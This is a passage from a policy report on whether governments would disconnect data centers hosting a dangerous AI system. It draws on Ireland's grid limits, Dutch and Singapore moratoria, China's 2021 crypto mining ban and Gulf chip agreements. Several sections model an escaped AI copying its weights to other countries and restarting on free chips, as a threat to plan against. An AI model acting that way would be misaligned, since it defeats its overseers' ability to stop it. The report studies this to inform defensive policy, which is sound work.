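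The arrangement suited ministers because they could assure investors abroad that Ireland welcomed data centers while an independent regulator turned most of them down on technical grounds. The regulator answers to a parliamentary committee, not to the minister, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament. A similar body might make it easier for a government to act against a dangerous AI system, since the decision would fall to officials who have a legal duty and don't face election. Ireland's energy regulator could not do this under its present duties, which cover the supply of energy and not how customers use it.

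### Reopening on conditions

On December 12, 2025, the regulator published a new policy that let data centers connect again if they helped to supply the grid. The requirements depend on the size of the connection, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), each roughly equal to a megawatt. Under the rules Matheson describes, cutting a site's grid connection would affect each size class differently. The last column of the table is inferred from those rules.

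| Size of connection | Generation the site must provide | Likely effect of cutting the grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | The site has only its backup power |
| 1 to 10 MVA | On-site generation that covers its full capacity | The site could keep running on its own plant |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its full capacity but has its own grid connection | The site has only its backup power, unless the owner can rewire it |

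Data centers in the two larger classes must also match at least 80% of their annual demand with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland. The regulator, the CRU, gives them six years to do so. On-site power, like Vantage's turbines in Loudoun, could keep data centers running through a grid cutoff, but mainly medium-sized ones. The largest sites, which are the most likely to run frontier models, would still be vulnerable to a cutoff.

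The law firm Pinsent Masons judged that the decision effectively ended the moratorium but would make investing in Ireland more complex. Matheson pointed out that power plants belonging to new data centers can bid only for one-year contracts for standing ready to supply the grid, a financial drawback because other new plants can normally win ten-year contracts. An environmental group has asked the courts to review the policy because it would let operators meet up to 20% of their demand with fossil fuels burned on site, according to A&L Goodbody.

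A month after the regulator's decision, the government published its *Large Energy User Action Plan*, which aims to attract AI companies, data centers and chipmakers to "green energy parks" near renewable power, mostly after 2030. The Irish Examiner's *Plan approval doesn't show Ireland 'rolling out the red carpet'* reports that ministers denied "rolling out the red carpet" and said they were giving the sector certainty. The plan offers little in the short run, because opportunities in Dublin will be "extremely limited" and planned grid investment up to 2030 includes nothing for data centers without existing connection contracts.

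The argument has continued through 2026. In September a parliamentary committee heard projections that data centers would take about 35% of the country's electricity by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026). In October an industry lobbyist complained that connection delays were deterring developers and that the government could solve the problem with the "stroke of a pen", according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). Both sides have given these warnings before, and each has partly got its way, since companies can apply for connections again but most will have to wait.

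### The data centers already running

None of these decisions closed an operating data center, and none seems to have been meant to. The CSO found that data centers' electricity consumption rose 91%, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, during what lawyers were calling a moratorium. Companies filled the buildings they had and finished those they had contracts for.

Irish grid operators have some power over data centers that are already running. To prevent a blackout in an extreme shortage, they can order some large customers to draw less electricity until the shortage ends. A data center with backup generators can keep computing throughout, and new data centers that meet the generation requirement are exempt from these orders. The 2025 policy also lets the operators reduce the amount of electricity a new data center may take from the grid if it fails to provide the generation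 or renewable power it promised. This penalty comes closer to disconnection. Matheson expects any such reduction to be temporary, although the policy does not say so.

The decision rule helps explain why the regulator restricted connections on the strength of a forecast, before any general blackout had happened. But conditions were unusually favorable to acting on a probable danger. The public company that runs the grid made the forecast from data it already had. Irish voters would have suffered the blackouts, so the government had strong reason to count the full harm. And, as in Loudoun, the restriction spared sites already running. A warning about a dangerous AI system might meet none of these conditions, and acting on it could mean switching off a site that belongs to one of the state's largest taxpayers.

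## Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Singapore: limits on new data centers

Amsterdam and Singapore stopped approving new data centers two years before Ireland's regulator restricted new connections. Both later let some building resume, although Amsterdam has since banned most of it again. Frankfurt kept approving data centers but began steering them into certain districts in 2022. None of the three closed a data center that was already running.

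### Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer

On July 11, 2019, the city councils of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, which contains Schiphol airport, each passed a "preparatory decision". This Dutch planning tool freezes building permits for a year while a council writes new rules. Nobody could appeal, according to Haarlemmermeer's official notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). The councils had few other ways to refuse a project. In many places zoning already allowed data centers, and the grid companies were legally required to supply them with power, the trade publication Computable reported. Projects already under way could continue, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019).

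The councils were short of electricity and land. Data centers used about 18% of Haarlemmermeer's electricity, according to the policy the municipality adopted after the pause (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020). The municipality also cited a forecast that new data centers in the Amsterdam region would need 2,500 MVA by 2030 and cover 250 hectares.

The same policy compared the importance of the region's data centers to that of Rotterdam's port, and warned that companies would move abroad if the region met none of the demand. But consultants had found little direct benefit to the region. They counted 2,400 jobs and €550 million of output, and saw no strong sign that data centers attract other technology firms. A second study attributed 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Haarlemmermeer to the industry as a whole.

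Haarlemmermeer ended its pause in October 2020, and Amsterdam adopted its new policy that December. Both municipalities then allowed growth up to a limit, which the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020) put at 750 MVA for Haarlemmermeer and 670 MVA for Amsterdam by 2030. Amsterdam's council had threatened stricter environmental rules but settled for negotiating targets with the operators, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*.

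Amsterdam's limit lasted less than three years. In October 2023 TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, announced that its network in the province was full, and in November the council froze permits for another year. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023) exempted projects already in preparation, up to a total of 350 MVA. In June 2025 the council adopted a policy it calls "no, unless", which bans new data centers and expansions above 2,000 square meters and 5 MVA. Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) expects no new large grid connections until about 2032 and wants the available power for housing, schools and care. Limiting data centers could also save the city from building three substations, which would take up about 21,000 square meters. NL Times (2025) reported that the city will reconsider the policy in 2030.

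To provide legal certainty, the ban exempts projects in the city's data center districts if their owners applied or opened talks before December 28, 2023, so building has continued. In July 2026 the data center company Equinix received a permit for an 80-megawatt site that the city had approved before the ban, according to NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026). Running at full power all year, the site would use about 700 million kilowatt-hours, roughly four-fifths of the amount used by all Amsterdam households. Equinix will build only one of the site's four towers for now, because the grid cannot supply the rest until about 2036.

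Some residents think the city has allowed too many data centers. In November 2026, several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data center, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). NL Times' *Noord-Holland forecasts surge in data centers to 92 sites* (2026) reports that the province that includes Amsterdam still expects to have 92 data centers by 2035, up from 67 in 2025.

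### The Dutch limit on very large sites

Separately, on February 16, 2022, Hugo de Jonge, the national minister for housing and planning, used a national version of the preparatory decision to block new data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts. He cited scarce land and the governing coalition's view that such sites use too much renewable energy for the value they bring (Minister voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening, *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters*, 2022). The freeze could last only nine months, so the government renewed it that November and again in 2023 (Staatscourant, 2023). A permanent rule took effect on January 1, 2024.

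The government restricted hyperscalers mostly in places where they had not yet built. Both the freeze and the permanent rule allowed very large sites in two northern municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland. According to Haarlemmermeer's policy, these municipalities had the only two hyperscale data centers in the Netherlands in 2020, one owned by Microsoft and the other by Google. Computable reported that the freeze also did not apply to a data center Meta was planning in Zeewolde.

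### Singapore's pause and its competitions

Singapore's national government told the industry in 2019 that it was temporarily pausing data center growth. The state's Economic Development Board explained that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy and that the country had climate commitments to meet. The state owns most of the land, which makes such a pause easy to enforce. Companies that already had authorization could still build, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

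In July 2022, Singapore replaced the pause with a competition in which companies propose projects and officials award a fixed amount of capacity to the best ones. In the first round, the Economic Development Board and the media and technology regulator awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators (EDB, 2023). The second round opened in December 2025 and drew more than 20 proposals. On August 21, 2026, the agencies provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026).

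The four winners promised to run more than half of their capacity on green energy and to use liquid cooling. The government also judged how much each project would add to Singapore's computing power for AI and to research with local partners, according to Pinsent Masons. Officials will decide in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round.

The two rounds add up to 280 megawatts in seven years, about a quarter of the 1,072 megawatts that BeBeez counted as already operating in Singapore. The government gave up a lot of growth, but the limit has improved its bargaining position because companies now compete to offer it more for each megawatt.

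### Growth across the border in Johor

Much of the construction that Singapore did not allow seems to have gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor had almost no data centers in 2020 but about 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO. In the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts operating, 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield cited in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Its operating capacity was about the same as Singapore's in BeBeez's count.

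Other counts differ because analysts distinguish built from unbuilt capacity in different ways. The consultancy JLL estimates that 850 megawatts are complete and 1,800 are under construction around Johor's capital (Ong, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*). Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024, up from 10 megawatts three years earlier. The 2024 figure probably includes unbuilt projects, since it exceeds the capacity Cushman & Wakefield found operating in 2026.

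Nobody appears to have measured how much of this growth the pause caused. The market analyst DC Byte describes Johor as a spillover market that emerged at the height of Singapore's moratorium, but also credits Johor's land and power supply and Malaysian officials' efforts to attract foreign operators. Cost also matters, since Singapore was the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, at $14.53 per watt, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* reported that by 2026 a JLL manager thought Johor had "clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market".

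If each of 20 applicants in Singapore's second round had asked for the 50 megawatts that each winner received, the government would have turned away 800 megawatts. That equals almost three-quarters of Johor's operating capacity, but only a fifth of its total including planned sites. This rough estimate could be too low, because companies may have asked for more or not applied at all. It could also be too high, because some losing bidders might have built in Johor anyway.

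Most of Johor's data centers opened after Singapore's pause ended in 2022, so the rationing since then has probably contributed at least as much to Johor's growth as the pause did. Even without any limit, Singapore would have had to roughly double its data centers to take what Johor now runs, and the island has little spare land. The limits probably started and sped up Johor's boom, but they are unlikely to explain most of what companies now plan there.

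Singapore's limit still served its purpose despite this displacement, because a data center in Johor uses Malaysian land, water and power. But displacement would defeat a limit meant to stop dangerous AI, because a system that escaped its operators' control in Johor could threaten Singapore as much as one at home, and Malaysia would decide whether to disconnect it. Companies can redirect a planned project fairly easily, but moving machines that are already running, as cryptocurrency miners did after China banned mining in 2021, is more disruptive.

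Malaysia may not welcome data centers indefinitely. Johor has attracted $35 billion of investment since Singapore's moratorium, but the country's first community protests against data centers also took place there in 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

### Frankfurt's zoning plan

Frankfurt restricted where data centers can be built but did not impose a moratorium. On June 9, 2022, its city council adopted a plan that divides the city into areas that are suitable for data centers, suitable with restrictions, or closed to them. The plan applies only to data centers that are not part of another company's own premises. DLA Piper's *Update on Frankfurt Data Centre Masterplan* (2022) lists seven districts with suitable areas, including Sossenheim, Gallus and Fechenheim. The city kept accepting projects in the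 suitable areas, and the plan has no end date. The Frankfurt City Planning Department's page on the plan, *Facilitating Data Centers*, calls data centers a business with a strong future but notes that they compete with other companies for commercial land.

The plan does not itself bind landowners. German planners must take it into account when they write the zoning plans that do, and the city had 15 of those in progress in June 2023, according to Kreisl's *Rechenzentren in Frankfurt am Main* (2023). In September 2025, Frankfurt was still confining new data centers to the same districts and the area around the Höchst industrial park, according to *Ergebnisse Potenzialanalyse* (2025), Fraunhofer IFAM's study of the city's heat supply.

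Electricity is a separate constraint. *Rechenzentren in FrankfurtRheinMain*, a guide for municipalities from the regional planning association (Regionalverband FrankfurtRheinMain), treats power consumption as one of several problems, along with land use and the displacement of other businesses. A full grid can delay a data center in a suitable district even though the council has not refused the project.

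| Place | Trigger | Level of government | Duration | Existing sites | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Shortage of grid capacity and land | Municipal | July 2019 to late 2020; Amsterdam froze permits again in November 2023 | Kept running | Limits on growth to 2030; in Amsterdam, a ban on most large projects since 2025 |
| Netherlands, very large sites | Land and renewable energy | National | February 2022 to the end of 2023 | Kept running | Permanent ban outside two municipalities |
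| Singapore | Land, water, energy and climate commitments | National | 2019 to 2022 | Kept running | Competitions for 80 and then 200 megawatts |
| Frankfurt | Competition for commercial land | Municipal | No pause; zoning plan since June 2022 | Kept running | Plan still in force |

### Refusing a project and closing one

These cases can be read as evidence that governments will put other interests above data center growth. Amsterdam is among Europe's main internet hubs, yet its council chose to save power for homes and schools. Singapore let a neighbor take business it could have had. Neither government seems to have lost much business confidence, since Singapore had at least five applicants for every place in its second round and Equinix is still building in Amsterdam on the city's terms. Lindblom and Block would have expected more hesitation from the governments and a harsher reaction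 from investors.

Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer had less to lose from limiting data centers than their status as an internet hub suggests. The consultants concluded that data centers mainly help the whole country digitalize and that the Amsterdam region gains little more than other places. The municipalities provided the land and grid capacity while most of the benefit went to people elsewhere, so refusing more data centers was fairly easy. The same reasoning could make a local government more willing to disconnect a dangerous facility, if it had the power.

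The opposing view is that the pauses are weak evidence, because refusing a project costs a government only future revenue, while closing a data center takes away revenue and services it already has. The governments' caution about existing rights supports this view. Amsterdam let companies proceed with projects they had not started to build. Haarlemmermeer commissioned two studies of the compensation it might owe because of its new rules, and kept both secret to protect its finances. As in Loudoun, the owners of working data centers could claim far more.

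Revenue explains only part of the difference, though. The consultants expected the Amsterdam region's 2,400 data center jobs to grow by 1,300 within five years. Closing every data center would therefore have eliminated less than twice as many jobs as five years without growth would have prevented. Losing the services would have been much more serious, because companies and public agencies rely on data centers for payments and online applications. The Dutch government is itself a customer. It closed 64 of its own computer centers, but only by moving their machines into four larger data centers, including at least one in Amsterdam. An emergency order might leave no time for such a move.

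None of these governments had much reason to close a data center. They were worried about future demand for land and power, which they could limit by refusing new projects. Their decision to leave existing sites open is therefore weak evidence that they would leave a site open if it became dangerous.

How much closing a data center differs from refusing to allow one also depends on what the data center does. Disconnecting a site that rents space to hundreds of companies would interrupt services across the economy. But if a single company uses a site only to train its next AI model, few outsiders depend on it from day to day. A host government that disconnected it would lose some current tax revenue and might face a lawsuit, but most of the loss would be future revenue, much as if it had refused to let the company build.

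## China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining and the cost of acting first

In 2021 China shut down its cryptocurrency mining industry, which was already running. Loudoun, Ireland, Amsterdam and Singapore all avoided taking such a step against a computing industry. Cryptocurrency miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle using specialized computers, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and earns new coins. The computers use a great deal of electricity and sit in warehouses that resemble simple data centers. China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country.

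### Orders from May to September

Inner Mongolia, a coal-burning region with about 8% of the world's Bitcoin mining, drafted plans to end mining there in February 2021. Its officials expected this to help them meet mandatory energy-saving targets, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). On May 21, a national government committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He promised a crackdown on mining and trading. China's cabinet had never targeted mining before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*.

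The provinces then cut off miners' power. On Friday, June 18, Sichuan ordered 26 suspected mining projects to close by Sunday, Shen and John (2021) reported for Reuters. Electricity companies also had to search for other miners among their customers, disconnect them immediately and report back within a week. Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan ordered similar crackdowns.

China issued detailed national rules only in September, after most of the mining machines had stopped. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* declared virtual-currency business illegal and made provincial governments responsible for enforcement. A second notice, from the national planning commission and ten other bodies, banned new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on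 virtual currency mining* (2021).

Officials gave financial risk, energy use and carbon emissions as their reasons. Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) adds a more immediate reason, citing a person who had attended government meetings. Demand from cryptocurrency miners had led coal producers to reopen idle mines without permission, and fatal accidents had increased. But Sichuan's cryptocurrency miners used mostly hydropower, so coal cannot have been the only concern.

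Earlier attempts to restrict mining had failed because local governments in some remote areas wanted the revenue. This time Inner Mongolia threatened to discipline officials who helped miners, and the September notice added the ban on new projects to the criteria Beijing used to judge local governments' energy saving. The US federal government has no comparable power over a Virginia county that depends on data center taxes.

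### What China gave up

The Chinese government does not appear to have published an estimate of the ban's cost, but mining revenue gives a rough sense of scale. In 2021, Bitcoin miners received about 900 new coins a day. At the late-May price of about $39,300, China's 46% share of global mining would have earned roughly $5.9 billion a year. That was about 0.03% of the Chinese economy, and miners spent much of it on electricity and machines.

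Miners and the provinces that hosted them bore most of the losses. Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it's for real)* reported plans to compensate those provinces for lost revenue with new data centers. The planning commission told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which the state wanted to keep. According to China Justice Observer, the notice described mining as contributing little to the economy or scientific progress.

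The ban shows that a determined state can shut down a large computing industry within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that China would do the same to an industry it valued, because C in the decision rule was small for cryptocurrency mining.

### Six months to recover

Analysts measure mining by hashrate, which is how many guesses at the puzzle all the machines make each second. They count it in exahashes, each a billion billion guesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings.

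China's share of global Bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Global hashrate then dropped by 38% in June 2021, and reported mining in China fell to zero (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). Global hashrate rose 20% over July and August, to about three-quarters of its level before the drop.

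Bitcoin's hashrate took about six months to recover. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021, and was almost back to its old level on December 21, at 194. It reached a record of 248 in February 2022.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
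| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The 2026 shares come from Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, published by the mining services company Luxor, and the rest from Cambridge.

These shares exaggerate how many machines had moved by August. If China's machines had shut down and nothing else had changed, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to about 31%. Absolute hashrate is a better measure. American hashrate grew from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January, though some of that growth came from new machines rather than ones relocated from China.

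Some mining had also never left China. When reported Chinese hashrate jumped from zero to 30 exahashes in September 2021, the Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so much capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept working behind foreign internet addresses and later stopped hiding their location. If so, Cambridge had counted some machines in China as foreign in August.

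Chinese authorities kept looking for miners after the ban. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data center operators to check their customers' activity and sign pledges not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge would pay higher electricity prices. Yet by October 2025 China had 14% of the world's mining, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025), which attributed this to cheap power and a data center boom in some provinces. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%, according to Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

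Philpot's figure for 2026 equals about 115 exahashes per second. Before the ban, China's 46% share amounted to no more than about 90. The ban has therefore not kept China's hash rate below its old level, although the covert miners probably use less electricity than the legal ones did, because newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity.

### Kazakhstan's welcome and cutoff

Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang and has cheap coal power, welcomed the miners who left. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that its government hoped to collect $1.5 billion in tax from mining over five years. Electricity demand grew by more than 6% in 2021, about three times the usual rate, and soon exceeded supply. Parts of the country had rolling blackouts from July. Officials mostly blamed unregistered miners, who they thought might be using twice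 as much power as registered ones. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that the country had seen practically no financial return.

Kazakhstan's state grid operator, KEGOC, first rationed the miners' electricity and then cut them off from January 24 to January 31, 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). A large blackout hit the region on January 25, but it began with a short circuit in Uzbekistan. KEGOC said in *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) that miners had not caused the blackout and that the restrictions were meant to protect households and the rest of the economy during a shortage.

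If Kazakhstan's government had received all the tax it hoped for, a week without mining would have cost it about $6 million. Cutting off the miners also freed electricity immediately, regardless of where they moved. The decision was therefore much easier than one to stop a dangerous activity that could continue abroad.

Some miners had already begun moving again, from Kazakhstan to Russia and the United States. Kazakhstan then raised taxes, introduced rationing and acted against illegal operators, and by 2026 it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. Philpot reports that it has since signed a decree offering miners tax exemptions. A government that cuts off an industry may therefore want it back later.

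### Who pays for acting first

China bore the loss of its legal industry alone, and other countries gained from it. Bitcoin's design made this gain almost automatic, because the network issues coins at about the same rate however many machines are running. Once the network had adjusted to the 38% drop after China's ban, each remaining machine earned about 60% more coins than before.

The effect on s, the share of harm that acting prevents, depends on which harm the government counts. If China wanted to reduce mining worldwide, the ban achieved little. If the reduction shrank steadily from 38% to nothing over six months, it would average 9.5% over the first year and about 2% over five years. These figures are somewhat too low, because worldwide mining would probably have grown further without the ban. The ban may even have increased carbon emissions, since the Cambridge researchers cite work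 suggesting that it worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

China's ban was more effective against domestic harms. Less cryptocurrency mining in Xinjiang meant less demand for coal from unsafe mines there, even if the same machines later ran on coal power in Kazakhstan. As with Singapore's limits, moving the activity abroad was enough to meet these local aims, but it would not be enough to protect against a dangerous AI system.

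### Moving machines and copying models

Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to relocate. The machines need electricity but only a slow internet connection, and each can work independently. Before the ban, miners moved them across China every year to follow cheap hydropower. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, according to Rauchs.

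Large AI clusters are much harder to move than mining machines. The chips that train a frontier model need very fast links between them and a building with dense power and heavy cooling. The chips are also scarce, and export controls may restrict where their owner can send them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a major new data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

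A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files. A model with a trillion numerical parameters stored in one byte each (an illustrative size) would fill one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes. The operator may already keep copies in several countries. Disconnecting the building where the model runs would then leave the software intact, and the operator, or the AI itself if it had escaped control, could restart it wherever suitable chips were available.

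The number of copies would still depend on hardware. If a disconnected site had been running a million copies and the free chips elsewhere could run 100,000, the population would fall by 90% until someone built more capacity or moved other work off existing machines. A shutdown could also stop a large training run for months if no other site had enough chips. Disconnection would therefore be more effective against AI that needs a huge number of copies or further training than against a system that can do its damage from a few servers. In the second case, s could fall almost to zero within an hour, compared with six months for Bitcoin.

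### The price of delay for an investor

The Carnegie researchers modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs the owner about $543 million, or more than 5% of the site's lifetime value, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubles and $338 million if the site loses typical state tax incentives. The researchers describe their conclusions as tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

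These numbers strengthen a company's threat to build elsewhere. A host that delays a project by a year cannot make up for it with ordinary tax breaks, and such a delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries. Officials should take the threat seriously if the company has not yet started building.

They have less reason to believe it about a site that is already running. Such a data center earns nearly $200 million a month when new, so a one-month shutdown would cost about as much as opening three months late ($178 million). The owner has already paid for the chips, which lose value while they sit idle, but moving them would keep them idle longer unless another building with power were ready. During a short shutdown, most owners would do better to comply, wait and try to get the order lifted.

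The host's larger worry is that a shutdown might deter other investors. If one shutdown convinced them that every new site had a 10% chance of losing a year's revenue, the expected loss would be at most about $240 million per site. That is less than half the cost of a year's delay, so a country that approved projects quickly might remain attractive even after disconnecting a site. Investors who feared repeated or permanent shutdowns would expect much larger losses.

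### When several hosts act together

Joint action would remove most of the disadvantage of acting first if the participating governments controlled nearly all the capacity that could run the dangerous system. Suppose ten countries each have a tenth of that capacity. Each would lose $5 billion by disconnecting its share and $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and each considers only its own losses. A country acting alone might prevent just 1% of the harm, because copies of the system would move to the other nine. Disconnecting would then be worth the cost only if the catastrophe were at least 50% likely. If all ten acted and prevented half the harm, that threshold would fall to 1% for each.

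The governments would need to agree in advance and act at almost the same time, because copying a model takes minutes. Each would also need a way to check that the others had disconnected their machines. Otherwise a country could keep its facilities running and take its neighbors' customers, as Kazakhstan took in miners from China.

Such an agreement would be easier to reach for AI than for mining, because AI compute is concentrated in a few places, while mining can restart anywhere with cheap power. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the European Union had less than 5%. If the United States and a few other large hosts acted together, millions of displaced copies would have little room to run elsewhere. Ireland or a single American state acting alone would not have that assurance. Even a broad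 agreement could fail against a system that needs only a few servers, because one government that refused to join or one hidden data center might be enough to keep it running.

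## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: what host states have promised the United States

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan to host some of the world's largest AI data centers, but they need American chips to fill them. The host government controls each site's land and power supply, and the United States controls exports of the chips, so both would influence any decision to disconnect a site. Both Gulf states made promises to Washington to get the chips. Their public promises cover who may use the technology, how to protect it and how much the hosts will invest in America, but not what should happen if an AI system running on the chips becomes dangerous.

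### The agreements and the chip licenses

On May 15, 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate its data centers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, which means passing American technology to people Washington has not approved. The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers and to reserve the computing power for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

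The full agreement behind the campus, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, does not appear to be public. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a short summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which lists a first data center of 1 gigawatt that meets American security standards, easier Emirati investment in the United States, and a joint working group to monitor progress. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

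Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, and even less of it is public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covers it in one sentence, which promises the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details. The two countries' foreign ministers also issued a joint statement on a Strategic AI Partnership, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* quotes at length. The statement covers chips, infrastructure, applications and investment, but describes expected benefits without setting specific obligations.

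The Commerce Department then let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publishing them. The approvals were small compared with the hosts' plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 chips of the previous version and more than 200 megawatts of capacity in December 2025. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

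In July 2026 the department went further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without individual licenses. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives further notice. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule does not define that phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The firm expects the rule to be a template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states.

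### Planned sites and their owners

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

Sources differ on how much of the campus will open in 2026. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said 200 megawatts in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), while his embassy later promised 500 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In mid-November, a press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". The first Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May, but no official announcement appears to confirm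 that the campus is running.

The Saudi state's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of Humain, and the state oil company Aramco owns 49% (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Humain wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and has arranged $667 million from another state fund. It has begun building with DataVolt at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026), and a contractor has won the infrastructure work for a much larger campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). Some of its customers are American. An 84-megawatt expansion includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed US company (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026), and Amazon plans to offer up to 50 megawatts with Humain by 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch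 First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026).

| Site | Builder or owner | Planned capacity | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | G42 builds; American companies operate | 5 gigawatts | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Oxagon | Humain and DataVolt | 1.5 gigawatts | Work under way on the first 100 megawatts |
| Humain's largest campus | Humain | 6 gigawatts | Infrastructure contract in place since September |

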